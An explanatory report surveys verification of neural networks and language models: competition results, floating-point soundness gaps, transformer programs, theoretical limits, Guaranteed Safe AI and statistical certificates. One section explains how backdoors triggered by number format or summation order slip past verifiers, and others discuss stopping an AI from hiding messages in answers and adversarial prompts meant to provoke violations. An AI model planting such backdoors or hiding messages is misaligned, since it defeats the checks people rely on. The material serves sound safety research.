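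The competition's counts of proofs also need some caution. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they can usually check a proof only by seeing whether another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 claims about the vision transformers, while no other tool reported more than 123. Nobody refuted ACT's answers, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out pictures with known counterexamples, so there was little chance of catching a mistake. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Another tool, SobolBox, sometimes reports a claim as proved after sampling many inputs, and its author acknowledges that such answers are unsound.

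Vibecheck took second place. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It did almost as well as the winner and gave no incorrect answers in the main track. Proofs that can be checked separately matter more when verifiers are written this quickly, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

### The distance to modus ponens

All the claims in the table are much simpler than "this model reasons by modus ponens", and network size alone does not explain the difference.

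The region of inputs that a proof covers is defined by simple numerical limits, such as every picture whose pixel values differ from a given picture's by at most 1/255. To verify modus ponens, the region would have to be every prompt that states "P" and "if P then Q" in some form. Whether a prompt belongs to that set depends on its meaning, which no inequality about token numbers or activations captures.

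The condition is also simple. To show that a label survives, the verifier proves that the label's output stays higher than the others. This proof doesn't depend on whether the label is right, so a classifier that calls every picture a dog would pass. A claim about inference has to specify which conclusions are correct and cover all the rounds of computation behind an answer.

Existing methods could probably prove at most a claim about a single token. For the base form of the rain question, a verifier could try to prove that the score of "Yes" stays above the score of "No" for every point in a small box around the numbers that represent the prompt. A proof would show that the answer is stable near that prompt, but it would not cover the same inference about contracts, whose prompts lie elsewhere. Even this proof would require bounds for a network far larger and more complicated than the vision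 transformers.

Even a proof about all such prompts would cover only the network's outputs, so it could not rule out that the network uses a separate routine for each subject.

### Claims about two runs

Checking consistency means comparing answers from more than one run, so the specification language must be able to describe several runs together. The competition's language, VNN-LIB, could not do this until 2026, because version 1.0 allowed conditions only on the inputs and outputs of a single network in a single run. Benchmark designers had to build anything more complicated into the network itself. For example, one benchmark compares a network's output with a formula that depends on its input, so its designers added a connection that copies the input to the output.

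Version 2.0 can express relational properties directly because a specification can declare several networks, or apply one network several times, and relate their inputs and outputs.

Monotonicity is a simple example. It requires that increasing a particular input never decreases the output. A counterexample is a pair of input vectors, x and x′, that differ only in that input, where x′ has the higher value but f(x) > f(x′). The network y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is not monotonic in a, because it outputs 1 when a = 0 and b = 1, but 0 when a = 1 and b = 1. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on both inputs.

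The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity claims, written only in version 2.0, about networks that give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Four tools refuted all 50, and a fifth refuted 47. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this benchmark, so it is unclear which inputs the claims concern and whether anyone should have expected them to hold. Training does not normally enforce monotonicity, so the failures are not very surprising. Still, the result shows that current tools can find a pair of inputs that violates a claim about two runs.

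Tools can also prove such claims. In a companion benchmark, which also uses only version 2.0, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 46 claims and refuted 4. The benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming includes some networks that estimate how many records match a query. Their estimates should be monotonic, because widening a query can't reduce the number of matches. The verifier proved all 194 claims in this benchmark, including some about monotonicity. Monotonicity resembles the rule that a team's chance of surviving the group stage must be at least as high as its chance of winning the tournament, so logical consistency can be proved when the network is small and "wider" has a numerical meaning.

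Proofs about two runs work better when the verifier analyzes both runs together. Suppose the claim is that swapping a and b leaves y unchanged. If the verifier bounds each run separately, it finds that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so for all it knows they could differ by as much as 1. If it keeps track of the shared inputs, the difference is

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a − b) = 0

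and the claim follows at once. PyRAT, the tool that came third, uses bounds that preserve relations between inputs and between networks in this way.

Version 2.0 removes only one obstacle for language models. It is easy to write "the second number is higher" as an inequality, but hard to write "the second question is the contrapositive of the first" as one. A specification could list such pairs one by one, but then a developer could run the model on each pair without a verifier.

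### When the proof holds but the program fails

Most proofs are about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results, so a correct proof may not apply to it.

The competition ran into this problem when checking counterexamples. Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 1, and a tool submits an input for which y is computed as 1.00005. That might be a real violation or the result of rounding. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions for a violation to within a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both be correct, because one tool could prove the exact claim while another refuted the slightly relaxed version.

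In 2026, the submitted input had to lie exactly within the allowed region. The organizers then ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software and sorted the results as follows:

- If the output violated the claim exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had "proved" the claim lost points.
- If the output violated the claim only after allowing for an error of 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its answer did not count against a tool that had proved the claim.

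Contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points, and this seems to have happened. On a benchmark of 50 claims about adaptive cruise control, alpha-beta-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, while two other tools each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one claim counted as both proved and refuted. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that validity in such borderline cases always depends on how the network is run.

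A violation of 0.00005 rarely matters in practice, but someone can make the gap between the two networks as large as they want. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented ways to find inputs that prove two verifiers unsound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave well in one computing environment and badly in another.

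Their simplest trick uses the fact that 32-bit arithmetic, a common format, can't represent every whole number above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The calculation

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

therefore gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in the more precise 64-bit format. A neuron that computes it detects which format the network is running in. The researchers added such a neuron to a classifier of handwritten digits and used it to switch on a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted. The classifier was 98.11 percent accurate in one format and 0.11 percent accurate in the other.

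Other detectors respond to the order in which a computer adds numbers. One adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it again, which gives 512. If the large number comes first, rounding removes each of the ones and the result is 0. With a different detector, one network was 0.11 percent accurate when a graphics processor handled one picture at a time and 98.11 percent accurate when the same processor handled ten together.

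Szász and colleagues tried ten verifier set-ups, including several based on a method at the core of alpha-beta-CROWN. A verifier that covered every possible deployment should have confirmed none of the test claims. All ten caught the easiest detector of order but missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the one with 512 ones. The backdoor with 512 ones never activated in the eight environments tested, so for now it is more of a theoretical risk.

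An honest developer wouldn't build such a network, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often proofs fail for ordinary networks. But an outsider may want a certificate because they don't trust the developer, and in that case a backdoor that the verifier can't detect is a serious weakness.

A proof in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds cover the deployed network if it adds in a fixed order and the verifier follows the same order and rounding rules. The batch-invariant kernels described earlier would provide a fixed order within a single set-up. The certificate would then have to name the hardware, software and number format along with the weights. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which limits rounding error, as a possible alternative.

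### Networks built for verification

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a network that is easier to verify. The mildest option is to train an ordinary network so that its bounds are tight. One of the competition's benchmarks uses image classifiers trained in this way. Among these, training for a stronger guarantee lowered accuracy considerably. A network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 classified 83.5 percent of pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove the label stable for 66.0 percent. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, these figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

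#### Transformer programs

A more radical option is to replace the network with a program that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, could carry out. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, work with a small language called C-RASP, whose main operation counts how many positions so far meet a condition. The following program, slightly reworded here, checks whether square brackets are balanced:

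- opened = the number of "[" so far
- closed = the number of "]" so far
- violation = opened is less than closed
- balanced = there has been no violation so far, and opened equals closed

For the text "[ ] ]", it gives:

| After reading | opened | closed | violation | balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| [ ] | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| [ ] ] | 1 | 2 | yes | no |

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has powerful verification tools. The tools can then try to prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts, or that one accepts only texts the other accepts. These claims cover texts of every length, far more than a box around one input. The tools can't settle every such question, because the general problem is undecidable. On the benchmarks the researchers tried, writing and verifying a program took at most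 300 seconds in total.

The researchers also developed a method for learning programs from examples. It makes random changes to a program and tends to keep those that improve it. So a C-RASP program can be a learned system whose rules people can read.

However, there is a lot the language can't express, such as whether a text contains an even number of a given letter. This matters for logic, because nested negations cancel out only if their number is even. The language also can't express whether the latest letter, ignoring a certain filler letter, was a "b". A system needs something similar to track a fact that changes during a story.

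These limits are partly deliberate, since transformers also have trouble learning such tasks. Researchers conjecture that C-RASP can express every task that a transformer can learn and still perform on texts longer than those it was trained on. But current translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for an idealized class of networks. Nobody can extract the program that a commercial model follows, so a proof about a C-RASP program does not by itself prove anything about an existing language model.

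#### Weights written from a specification

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build a neural network without training or examples. A language model reads a description in plain English, such as the rules of a calendar, and writes a short Python program that sets every weight in a small network. The researchers then try to prove that the network is exactly right on every input in a stated range.

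The researchers certified 12 of 15 such networks, whose tasks include finding the day of the week for a date, checking a card number and measuring distances in a maze. Of the other three, one calculates tax to within $1.90, and two handle noisy signals that have no exactly right answer. The day-of-week network was wrong when first written because the model had recalled one constant incorrectly, which made the answer for every date a day off. It passed after the researchers corrected the constant.

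The certificates hold for the network as a computer runs it, with rounding, as well as for the ideal network with exact arithmetic. In the simplest case, the weights and inputs are whole numbers, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents exactly up to 2²⁴. If the absolute values of the terms in a sum total no more than 2²⁴, the terms can be added in any order without rounding. Running the network on every possible input then proves the result for every order of addition. Because there are 10¹⁶ possible inputs for card numbers, the researchers instead tracked the 145 states that the network's running total can reach, which took a tenth of a second.

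This guarantee closes the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited, but only under stated conditions. It fails if the hardware uses a less precise format or if the software replaces some of the arithmetic with certain faster methods. A network can also give a wrong answer without warning for inputs outside its range. The day-of-week network, for example, returns a weekday even for a date that doesn't exist.

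One certified network, which finds shortest paths, has a cutoff like the one in Kripke's argument. It is exact for distances up to 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted that on a path with steps of length 5 it would first fail at step 820, where the distance is 4,100, and it did. Tests on short paths would not have revealed the cutoff, but the proof establishes exactly where it is.

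To see whether the method works on new problems, the researchers generated 30 random specifications and gave each one to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. They certified 25 of the resulting networks as exact at the first attempt. The other five calculated tax and came within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar. The researchers tested this in one fixed set-up but did not prove it for every order of addition. A smaller, freely available model passed 23 of the 30. All the prompts contained a hint about how to build such networks, so the results may overstate what the models could do without it.

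The certificates apply to the networks, not to the language model that wrote them. The method also requires specifying the right answer for every input in the range. Anyone who can do that can usually write an ordinary program instead, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues agree that a program is simpler for a standalone rule. They think certified networks are useful where the hardware can run only networks, or where a larger model combines learned parts with exact ones.

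## General limits on proving how a system reasons

Some obstacles to verifying a language model are practical, and better tools may remove them. Others are mathematical theorems, each of which depends on assumptions about the system, the claim or what the verifier can see. Because of these assumptions, the theorems do not show that nobody can ever certify an AI system, although people sometimes cite them as proof of this.

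### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. Panigrahy and Sharan explain in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that a semantic property concerns what a program does, such as whether it always stops, rather than its text, such as whether it contains a loop. They call a property non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

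The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Take the property of answering "Yes" to the base form of the rain question, and suppose a checker could always tell whether a program has it. To find out whether some program M stops on an input x, someone could write a new program that:

1. runs M on x and ignores the result
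2. prints "Yes", whatever the question was.

The new program answers "Yes" exactly when M stops. Applying the checker to it would therefore reveal whether M stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct answer for every possible program, but it allows a proof about one particular program, or a sound verifier that sometimes returns no answer. Developers can also write programs that are easy to verify, as Jiang and colleagues did in C-RASP.

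Strictly, the theorem covers only properties of a program's outputs. Whether a model uses the same procedure for weather and contracts is not such a property, because two programs can give identical answers in different ways. But a similar argument applies to many claims about inner workings. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever reach a certain internal step, because a programmer could place that step just after another program, M, and the checker would then have to determine whether M halts.

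### Bounded models and unbounded traces

Rice's theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. A network that computes with a fixed number of digits and reads at most n tokens has only finitely many possible inputs. If its answers also have a maximum length, an examiner could in principle run it on every input under greedy decoding and compare the results, so any property of its answers is decidable.

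If a reasoning trace can grow without limit, the model can use it as unlimited memory. Theorists have shown that idealized transformers with such traces can carry out any computation a computer can, so no checker could decide in every case whether one will reach an answer.

Actual models can read only a limited amount of text. Suppose a model uses only the last L tokens. Under greedy decoding, those tokens determine the next one. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only Vᴸ possible windows, so a model that never stops must eventually return to an earlier window and loop forever. Whether it reaches an answer is then decidable again, even though its trace can be endless. An agent that saves notes in files and reads them later is closer to the unlimited case. Its disk is also finite, but it has so many possible states that decidability in principle doesn't help in practice.

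### Why ReLU networks can be hard to verify

Finite problems can still take far too long to solve. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to determine whether some input to a given network satisfies a set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. A verifier has to solve this problem when it looks for a counterexample.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

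One way to see the difficulty is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all of them true together. The network has one input for each letter, between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and computes for this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if all three are false. An input could cheat by setting A and B to 0.5, so the network also computes

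ReLU(2A − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2A)

which equals 1 only when A is exactly 0 or 1, and does the same for the other letters. An input that makes all these outputs equal 1 is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, including those that defeat all known methods.

The theorem concerns the hardest cases and does not predict how long it will take to verify a particular network. If bounds leave the signs of 100 ReLU inputs undetermined, there can be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations to consider, but good bounds often determine most of the signs. The best verifier in the 2026 competition settled nearly all the instances.

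NP-completeness also implies that, unless a widely held conjecture is wrong, some true claims about ReLU networks have only proofs that are enormous compared with the network, whatever format the proofs take. By contrast, a single counterexample is enough to refute a false claim. A simple checker makes long proofs easier to trust but doesn't shorten them.

Transformers can be harder still. Marco Sälzer and colleagues showed in 2024 that no program can always decide whether an idealized transformer accepts at least one input, if inputs can have any length. The question becomes decidable when the transformer computes with a fixed number of digits, but in some settings it has been proven, not just conjectured, that no method can be fast in every case.

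Other theorems concern what transformers can compute. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes results for simplified transformers in which each attention head attends to exactly one earlier position. These transformers can recognize only a limited class of patterns. Like C-RASP programs, they can't compute whether the number of negations is even, so an examiner can know, without inspecting the weights, that nobody could truthfully certify such a network to handle any number of nested negations in one pass. This result does not apply to language models, which spread their attention over many positions.

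### Testing a model from outside

An auditor who can't see a model's weights has to rely on its answers, and Agarwal and colleagues state a limit on what those answers can prove. A sound verifier that only queries the model may need a number of queries proportional to the number of strings to verify a claim about all strings of up to n tokens.

Suppose a verifier declares a claim proved for one model without having tried a certain string. A second model could give the same answers as the first on every string the verifier tried, but violate the claim on the one it skipped. The verifier would then wrongly declare the claim proved for the second model too. Kripke's cutoff rule relies on the same gap in the evidence, but its exception covers long prompts instead of a single string.

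With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings of exactly ten tokens is

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁴⁶

and shorter strings add only 0.002 percent. At a billion billion queries a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10²¹ years. Even the base form of the rain question is longer than ten tokens.

Checking consistency requires comparing pairs of answers. If the model is deterministic, an examiner can run it once on every string, store the answers, and compare them without querying the model again.

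The bound assumes that the verifier knows only the model's answers. Reliable knowledge of the weights can replace many queries, as in Gross and colleagues' compact proofs. Agarwal and colleagues argue that practical verification needs structured sets of inputs, such as all strings that fit a given pattern. Structure helps, but a verifier that sees only answers would still have to try every string that fits the pattern. The bound also applies only to proofs, not to statistical claims.

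### Approximating a transformer with an automaton

In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues proposed replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyze. It has a fixed number of states and reads one symbol at a time. Each move between states has a weight, and so does stopping. For example, an automaton with one state might give a weight of 0.5 to the letter a, 0.3 to b and 0.2 to stopping. The probability of the string "ab" is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. With several states, the automaton multiplies the weights along each possible path and adds the results. Computer scientists already have methods for comparing automata and checking their properties.

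The proposed conversion has two stages. Attention computes a weighted average:

h = Σᵢ vᵢ exp(q · kᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

where vᵢ is the information at position i, and q and kᵢ determine how much attention that position gets. A network that reads one token at a time can compute this average by keeping running totals for the top and bottom of the fraction. This gives a recurrent network, a type that carries a summary of the text forward as it reads.

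The second stage approximates the recurrent network with an automaton, using a table with a row for each possible beginning of a string and a column for each possible ending. Each entry is the network's output for the combined string. A theorem from the 1960s connects the number of independent rows in the full, infinite table to the number of states the automaton needs. If a simpler table is close to the one computed, the automaton built from it is close to the network, with a bound on the error.

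The conversion covers only a single layer of attention, while large language models have dozens. The layer that Agarwal and colleagues define also has no information about word order. Each token's numbers depend only on which token it is, and a sum is the same in any order. The layer therefore gives the same output for these two prompts, which contain the same symbols and end with the same one:

- if R then W . R . W ?
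- if W then R . R . W ?

W follows in the first case but not the second, so no system of this kind can reliably distinguish modus ponens from a well-known fallacy.

The table also grows exponentially with the length of the strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The paper's guarantee for individual strings would then cover only strings of up to two tokens. There are about 2.5 billion of these, and running the model on each of them would take much less computation than building the table.

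The paper's second method tests whether samples from a model fit a known automaton. The number of samples it needs also grows exponentially. As stated, the test has to accept differences just below a threshold and reject those just above it, which no finite sample can do reliably. Agarwal and colleagues suggest ways to make the conversion more efficient, but acknowledge that they have not been able to try the approach on real transformers. It is still a research direction and not yet a way to verify language models.

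### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan's paper, from the 2026 conference FORC, contains a theorem that sounds like a direct obstacle to certification. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- Accuracy: the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". If its answers are partly random, every answer it has any chance of giving must be right.
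- Trust: some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- Human-level reasoning: whenever a person can prove the solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The proof adapts arguments by Gödel and Turing. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop. In the simplest version, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that works as follows:

1. Run A to find out whether it judges that G always stops.
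2. If A answers "yes", run forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answers "yes", G runs forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore can't answer "yes", so G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this argument that G always stops, but A can't give that answer.

This version assumes that A is deterministic and always finishes. The full proof avoids both assumptions by giving G a record of a supposed run of A, which G checks instead of running A.

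Limiting the time does not remove the problem. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it won't stop within T steps, but A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. If a developer builds an improved system that handles G correctly, the same construction produces a new program that the improved system can't judge.

The definition of accuracy is so strict that the theorem is of little use for ordinary language models. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from all of them has some chance of giving any short answer to any question, right or wrong. Such a model can't be accurate in the paper's sense. It may still count as a human-level reasoner on yes-or-no problems, because any chance of giving the right answer is enough. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine how often the model is right.

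Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for calibrated systems, whose probabilities for an answer may be off by up to 0.25. This version allows more error, but the 0.25 limit applies to each program separately. Calibration is usually defined as an average over many predictions, so some individual estimates can be badly wrong.

The accuracy condition better fits a sound verifier, or a system that releases only answers that a proof checker has accepted. Any trusted system of this kind will be unable to confirm some true claim that its users can confirm. The verifier could still confirm every claim that its users care about. The programs in the proof refer to the system itself, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems despite this limit.

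The theorem doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and the paper doesn't claim this. The human proof that G stops assumes that A is accurate, which could be false. The only reason A can't safely give the same answer is that G reacts to A's output. A person would be in the same position if a program reacted this way to their answers.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

An engineer can avoid many of these difficulties by verifying what a system does instead of how it reasons. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining an AI system with three components:

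- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For example, an AI system might propose changes to an electrical grid. The world model would give the range of voltages that each change could cause, and the specification would state which voltages are safe. If the verifier could not show that a change keeps the voltage within the safe range, the change would not go ahead.

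In a critique of this approach, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols rather than to the physical world. He doubts that anyone can build accurate enough models of the most serious threats, or collect the data such models need. He thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless, for example, would require simulating whole human bodies. AI might eventually help with this, but probably too late.

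Dickson also says the approach's supporters hope for failure rates of 0 percent. Martinez Suñe replies that this is unfair because the specification can involve probabilities of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does allow bounds on the probability of a violation, as well as absolute proofs.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers Dickson's main objection by distinguishing a sound model from an exact one. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the actual temperature, and that is enough for the proof if every temperature below 50 is safe. For DNA, Ammann suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter human cells, instead of simulating a body. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, but that is acceptable for a cautious rule.

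The distinction is correct, and it weakens the argument that a proof requires a perfect simulation. But someone still has to show that the cautious model leaves nothing out. In the DNA example, the guarantee depends on being sure that certain proteins do not interact, which a good prediction of their behaviour does not prove. Ammann also gives the example of a table-tennis robot that learned in a simulation and beats most human players. The simulation was good enough for table tennis but had no certified limit on its error, so the example is stronger evidence that models can be useful than that they can support guarantees.

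Ammann also proposes limiting how far into the future a proof has to cover. A powerful AI controller could run alongside a simpler, trusted one. Before each step, the verifier would check only that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the next steps might make recovery impossible, the simpler controller would take over. This avoids having to predict everything the powerful controller might do, but it requires a safe state to return to. An electrical grid may have one, but false legal advice may be impossible to take back once a client has acted on it.

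Another proposal would prevent an AI system from hiding messages in its solutions. If a verifier proves that a solution is the only correct one, the system can only give that solution or give no answer, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. Most requests in ordinary language have many acceptable answers, so this would rarely work for a chatbot.

The other main critique that Ammann answers is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds supports using formal tools, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. In a comment on Ammann's post, he objects that supporters point to narrow, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI to argue that it is necessary. He also calls the approach "vaporware", meaning promised software that doesn't exist. Another commenter replies that the label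 is premature, because the position paper was less than a year old and funded projects were under way.

The two sides are closer on language models than this exchange suggests. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, agrees in the same discussion that directly proving bounds on transformers' behaviour is unlikely to be practical. He wants a "gatekeeper" to check the actions transformers propose instead.

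### ARIA's attempt to build it

The largest test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a research programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* and related pages describe an original plan with three parts: developing languages and tools for writing world models and checking proofs, using machine learning to build the models and train verifiable systems, and demonstrating the results in real applications. ARIA aimed to produce a gatekeeper with quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

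In June 2025, ARIA offered £18 million for a single team to lead the second phase of the machine-learning part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). But late that year, it redirected its efforts away from this part and expanded the work on tools. It later moved the applications part towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as programme director.

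ARIA says it made the change in response to rapid progress in AI. That is a plausible reason to concentrate on tools, since stronger models can write more of the proofs. Cybersecurity also suits formal methods better than most of the physical world does, because a program's code is already an exact description of it. But the change moves the programme away from the hardest parts of the original proposal, which were modelling complex physical systems and training AI systems that come with guarantees.

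By October 2026, the programme had funded research teams and published a revised plan, and it was accepting new proposals until the end of the month. ARIA still planned to turn its tools into open, usable infrastructure. The programme does not appear to have produced the autonomous system with quantitative guarantees that it set out to demonstrate. Such a system may still be possible, but anyone who needs a certificate now can't rely on it.

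## Statistical certificates

An examiner can bound how often a large language model fails, usually without needing its weights, even though proving a claim about every input is infeasible.

### Counting failures

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the questions in some distribution. The probability that n independent draws contain no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An examiner who sees n clean trials can reject every value of p for which this probability is below 5 percent. The largest value left is

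p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, the examiner can claim a failure rate below about 1 percent (the calculated bound is 0.994 percent). A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, or five weeks at one trial a second. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

The 95 percent confidence means that a model with a true failure rate above 1 percent will pass at most about 5 percent of such tests. It doesn't mean that a particular model that passed has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the model was below the limit.

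When there are failures, examiners usually use a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k failures in n trials, the upper limit is the value of p that satisfies

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. At this failure rate, a result as good as the one observed, or better, has a probability of only 5 percent. Three failures in 300 trials give an upper limit of about 2.6 percent, although the observed rate is 1 percent. A similar calculation gives a lower limit. A two-sided interval at 95 percent confidence allows 2.5 percent for error at each end, so its upper limit for 300 clean trials is 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent.

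The method assumes nothing about how the model works, but the trials must be independent and have the same probability of failure. The examiner must also count every attempt. Suppose a developer tests 20 unrelated models on 299 questions each, and every model has a failure rate just above 1 percent. Each has about a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Dividing the permitted 5 percent among the 20 models corrects for this, but each model must then complete 597 trials without a failure.

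### Drawing whole families

A test of consistency has to count each family of equivalent questions as one trial. GPT-5.4-mini answered almost all of Gu and Chen's base questions correctly but failed on two fifths of the families, so a certificate based only on the base questions would not have measured its consistency.

An examiner who draws 300 families of five questions and finds no inconsistency has run 300 trials. Counting each question as a trial would lower the bound from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, but the five answers in a family concern the same sentences, so their errors may be correlated.

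A bound on the error rate for single answers also limits the share of families that contain a wrong answer. If 1 percent of answers are wrong, averaged over the five forms, at most 5 percent of families contain a wrong answer. But this method needs an answer key and trials on all five forms, while comparing the answers within a family gives the bound the examiner wants directly.

### Writing the distribution down

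Someone still has to define the distribution. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for doing so. A program in this language starts from a graph, whose nodes hold pieces of text and whose edges connect related ones. It specifies how to draw nodes at random and turn them into prompts. One example tests whether a model gives harmful answers during a conversation:

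1. Draw a question at random from a graph of dangerous questions.
2. Draw a related question, and then one related to that, without repeating any.
3. Put the three questions to the model in one conversation.
4. Have an automated judge assess the answers, and count a success only if all three are safe.

The software repeats this n times and can then calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval. Each conversation is one trial, so the answers within it don't need to be independent. An examiner could handle the rain question the same way, asking the three forms in separate sessions on each run and recording whether the answers match.

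The runs are independent only if nothing carries over between them. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require any outside tool, such as an automated judge, to keep no memory of earlier runs and to stay unchanged throughout the test. An auditor can also read a written program to see which prompts a certificate covers.

They used the language to test Qwen-VL, a model that processes images as well as text, on driving scenes. They found with high confidence that the probability of a safe response was at most 10 percent for right turns in rainy weather. A bad result like this is easier to act on than a good one, because failing on most such scenes is reason enough not to let the model drive, while a low failure rate on right turns would not show how it handles left turns.

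### Bounding all the responses to a prompt

When a model samples its answers, each trial depends on chance both in the prompt the examiner draws and in the response the model gives. An examiner with access to the model's probabilities does not have to rely on sampling for the response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that calculates bounds on the probability that the response to a given prompt satisfies a property, provided a program can check that property from the response.

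The verifier builds a tree of tokens. Each path from the root is the opening of a possible response, and multiplying the token probabilities along the path gives the probability of that opening. The verifier then repeats these steps:

1. It selects the most probable opening or finished response that it has not yet dealt with.
2. If the response is unfinished, it runs the model once and adds a branch for each possible next token.
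3. If the response is finished, it runs the checking program and records whether the response satisfies or violates the property.

At every stage, the total probability of 1 consists of a satisfying part S, a violating part V and an unresolved part U. The unresolved responses could all turn out to satisfy the property, or none of them could, so the probability P of a satisfying response obeys

S ≤ P ≤ S + U = 1 − V

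Suppose the prompt is the base form of the rain question and the property is that the response concludes "Yes". If S is 0.7, V is 0.2 and U is 0.1, then P lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Suppose the verifier next checks a response with a probability of 0.04. The bounds become 0.74 and 0.8 if the response satisfies the property, or 0.7 and 0.76 if it doesn't.

These bounds have no confidence level because they don't depend on a sample of responses. But they depend on the computed probabilities, which can vary slightly between runs. Wadhwa and colleagues give this variation as one reason two of their experiments classified a few prompts differently.

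An invented example in the paper shows how quickly the bounds can narrow. The prompt asks for a command that lists files, and a response violates the property if it contains a command that deletes files or changes permissions, or names the password file. After eight runs of the model, the verifier has found satisfying responses with a total probability of 0.58 and one violating response, which deletes the user's files, with a probability of 0.09. P is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. The upper bound would fall to 0.83 if the verifier rejected a response as soon as a forbidden command appeared, since no later token can undo the violation.

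The verifier stops when every unresolved piece has a probability below a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this kind can reach the tolerance with fewer runs of the model. But if many pieces remain unresolved, their total probability can still be large.

### What BEAVER found

The researchers tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. For each task, they drew 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was above 10 percent. For comparison, they used a verifier that samples whole responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses.

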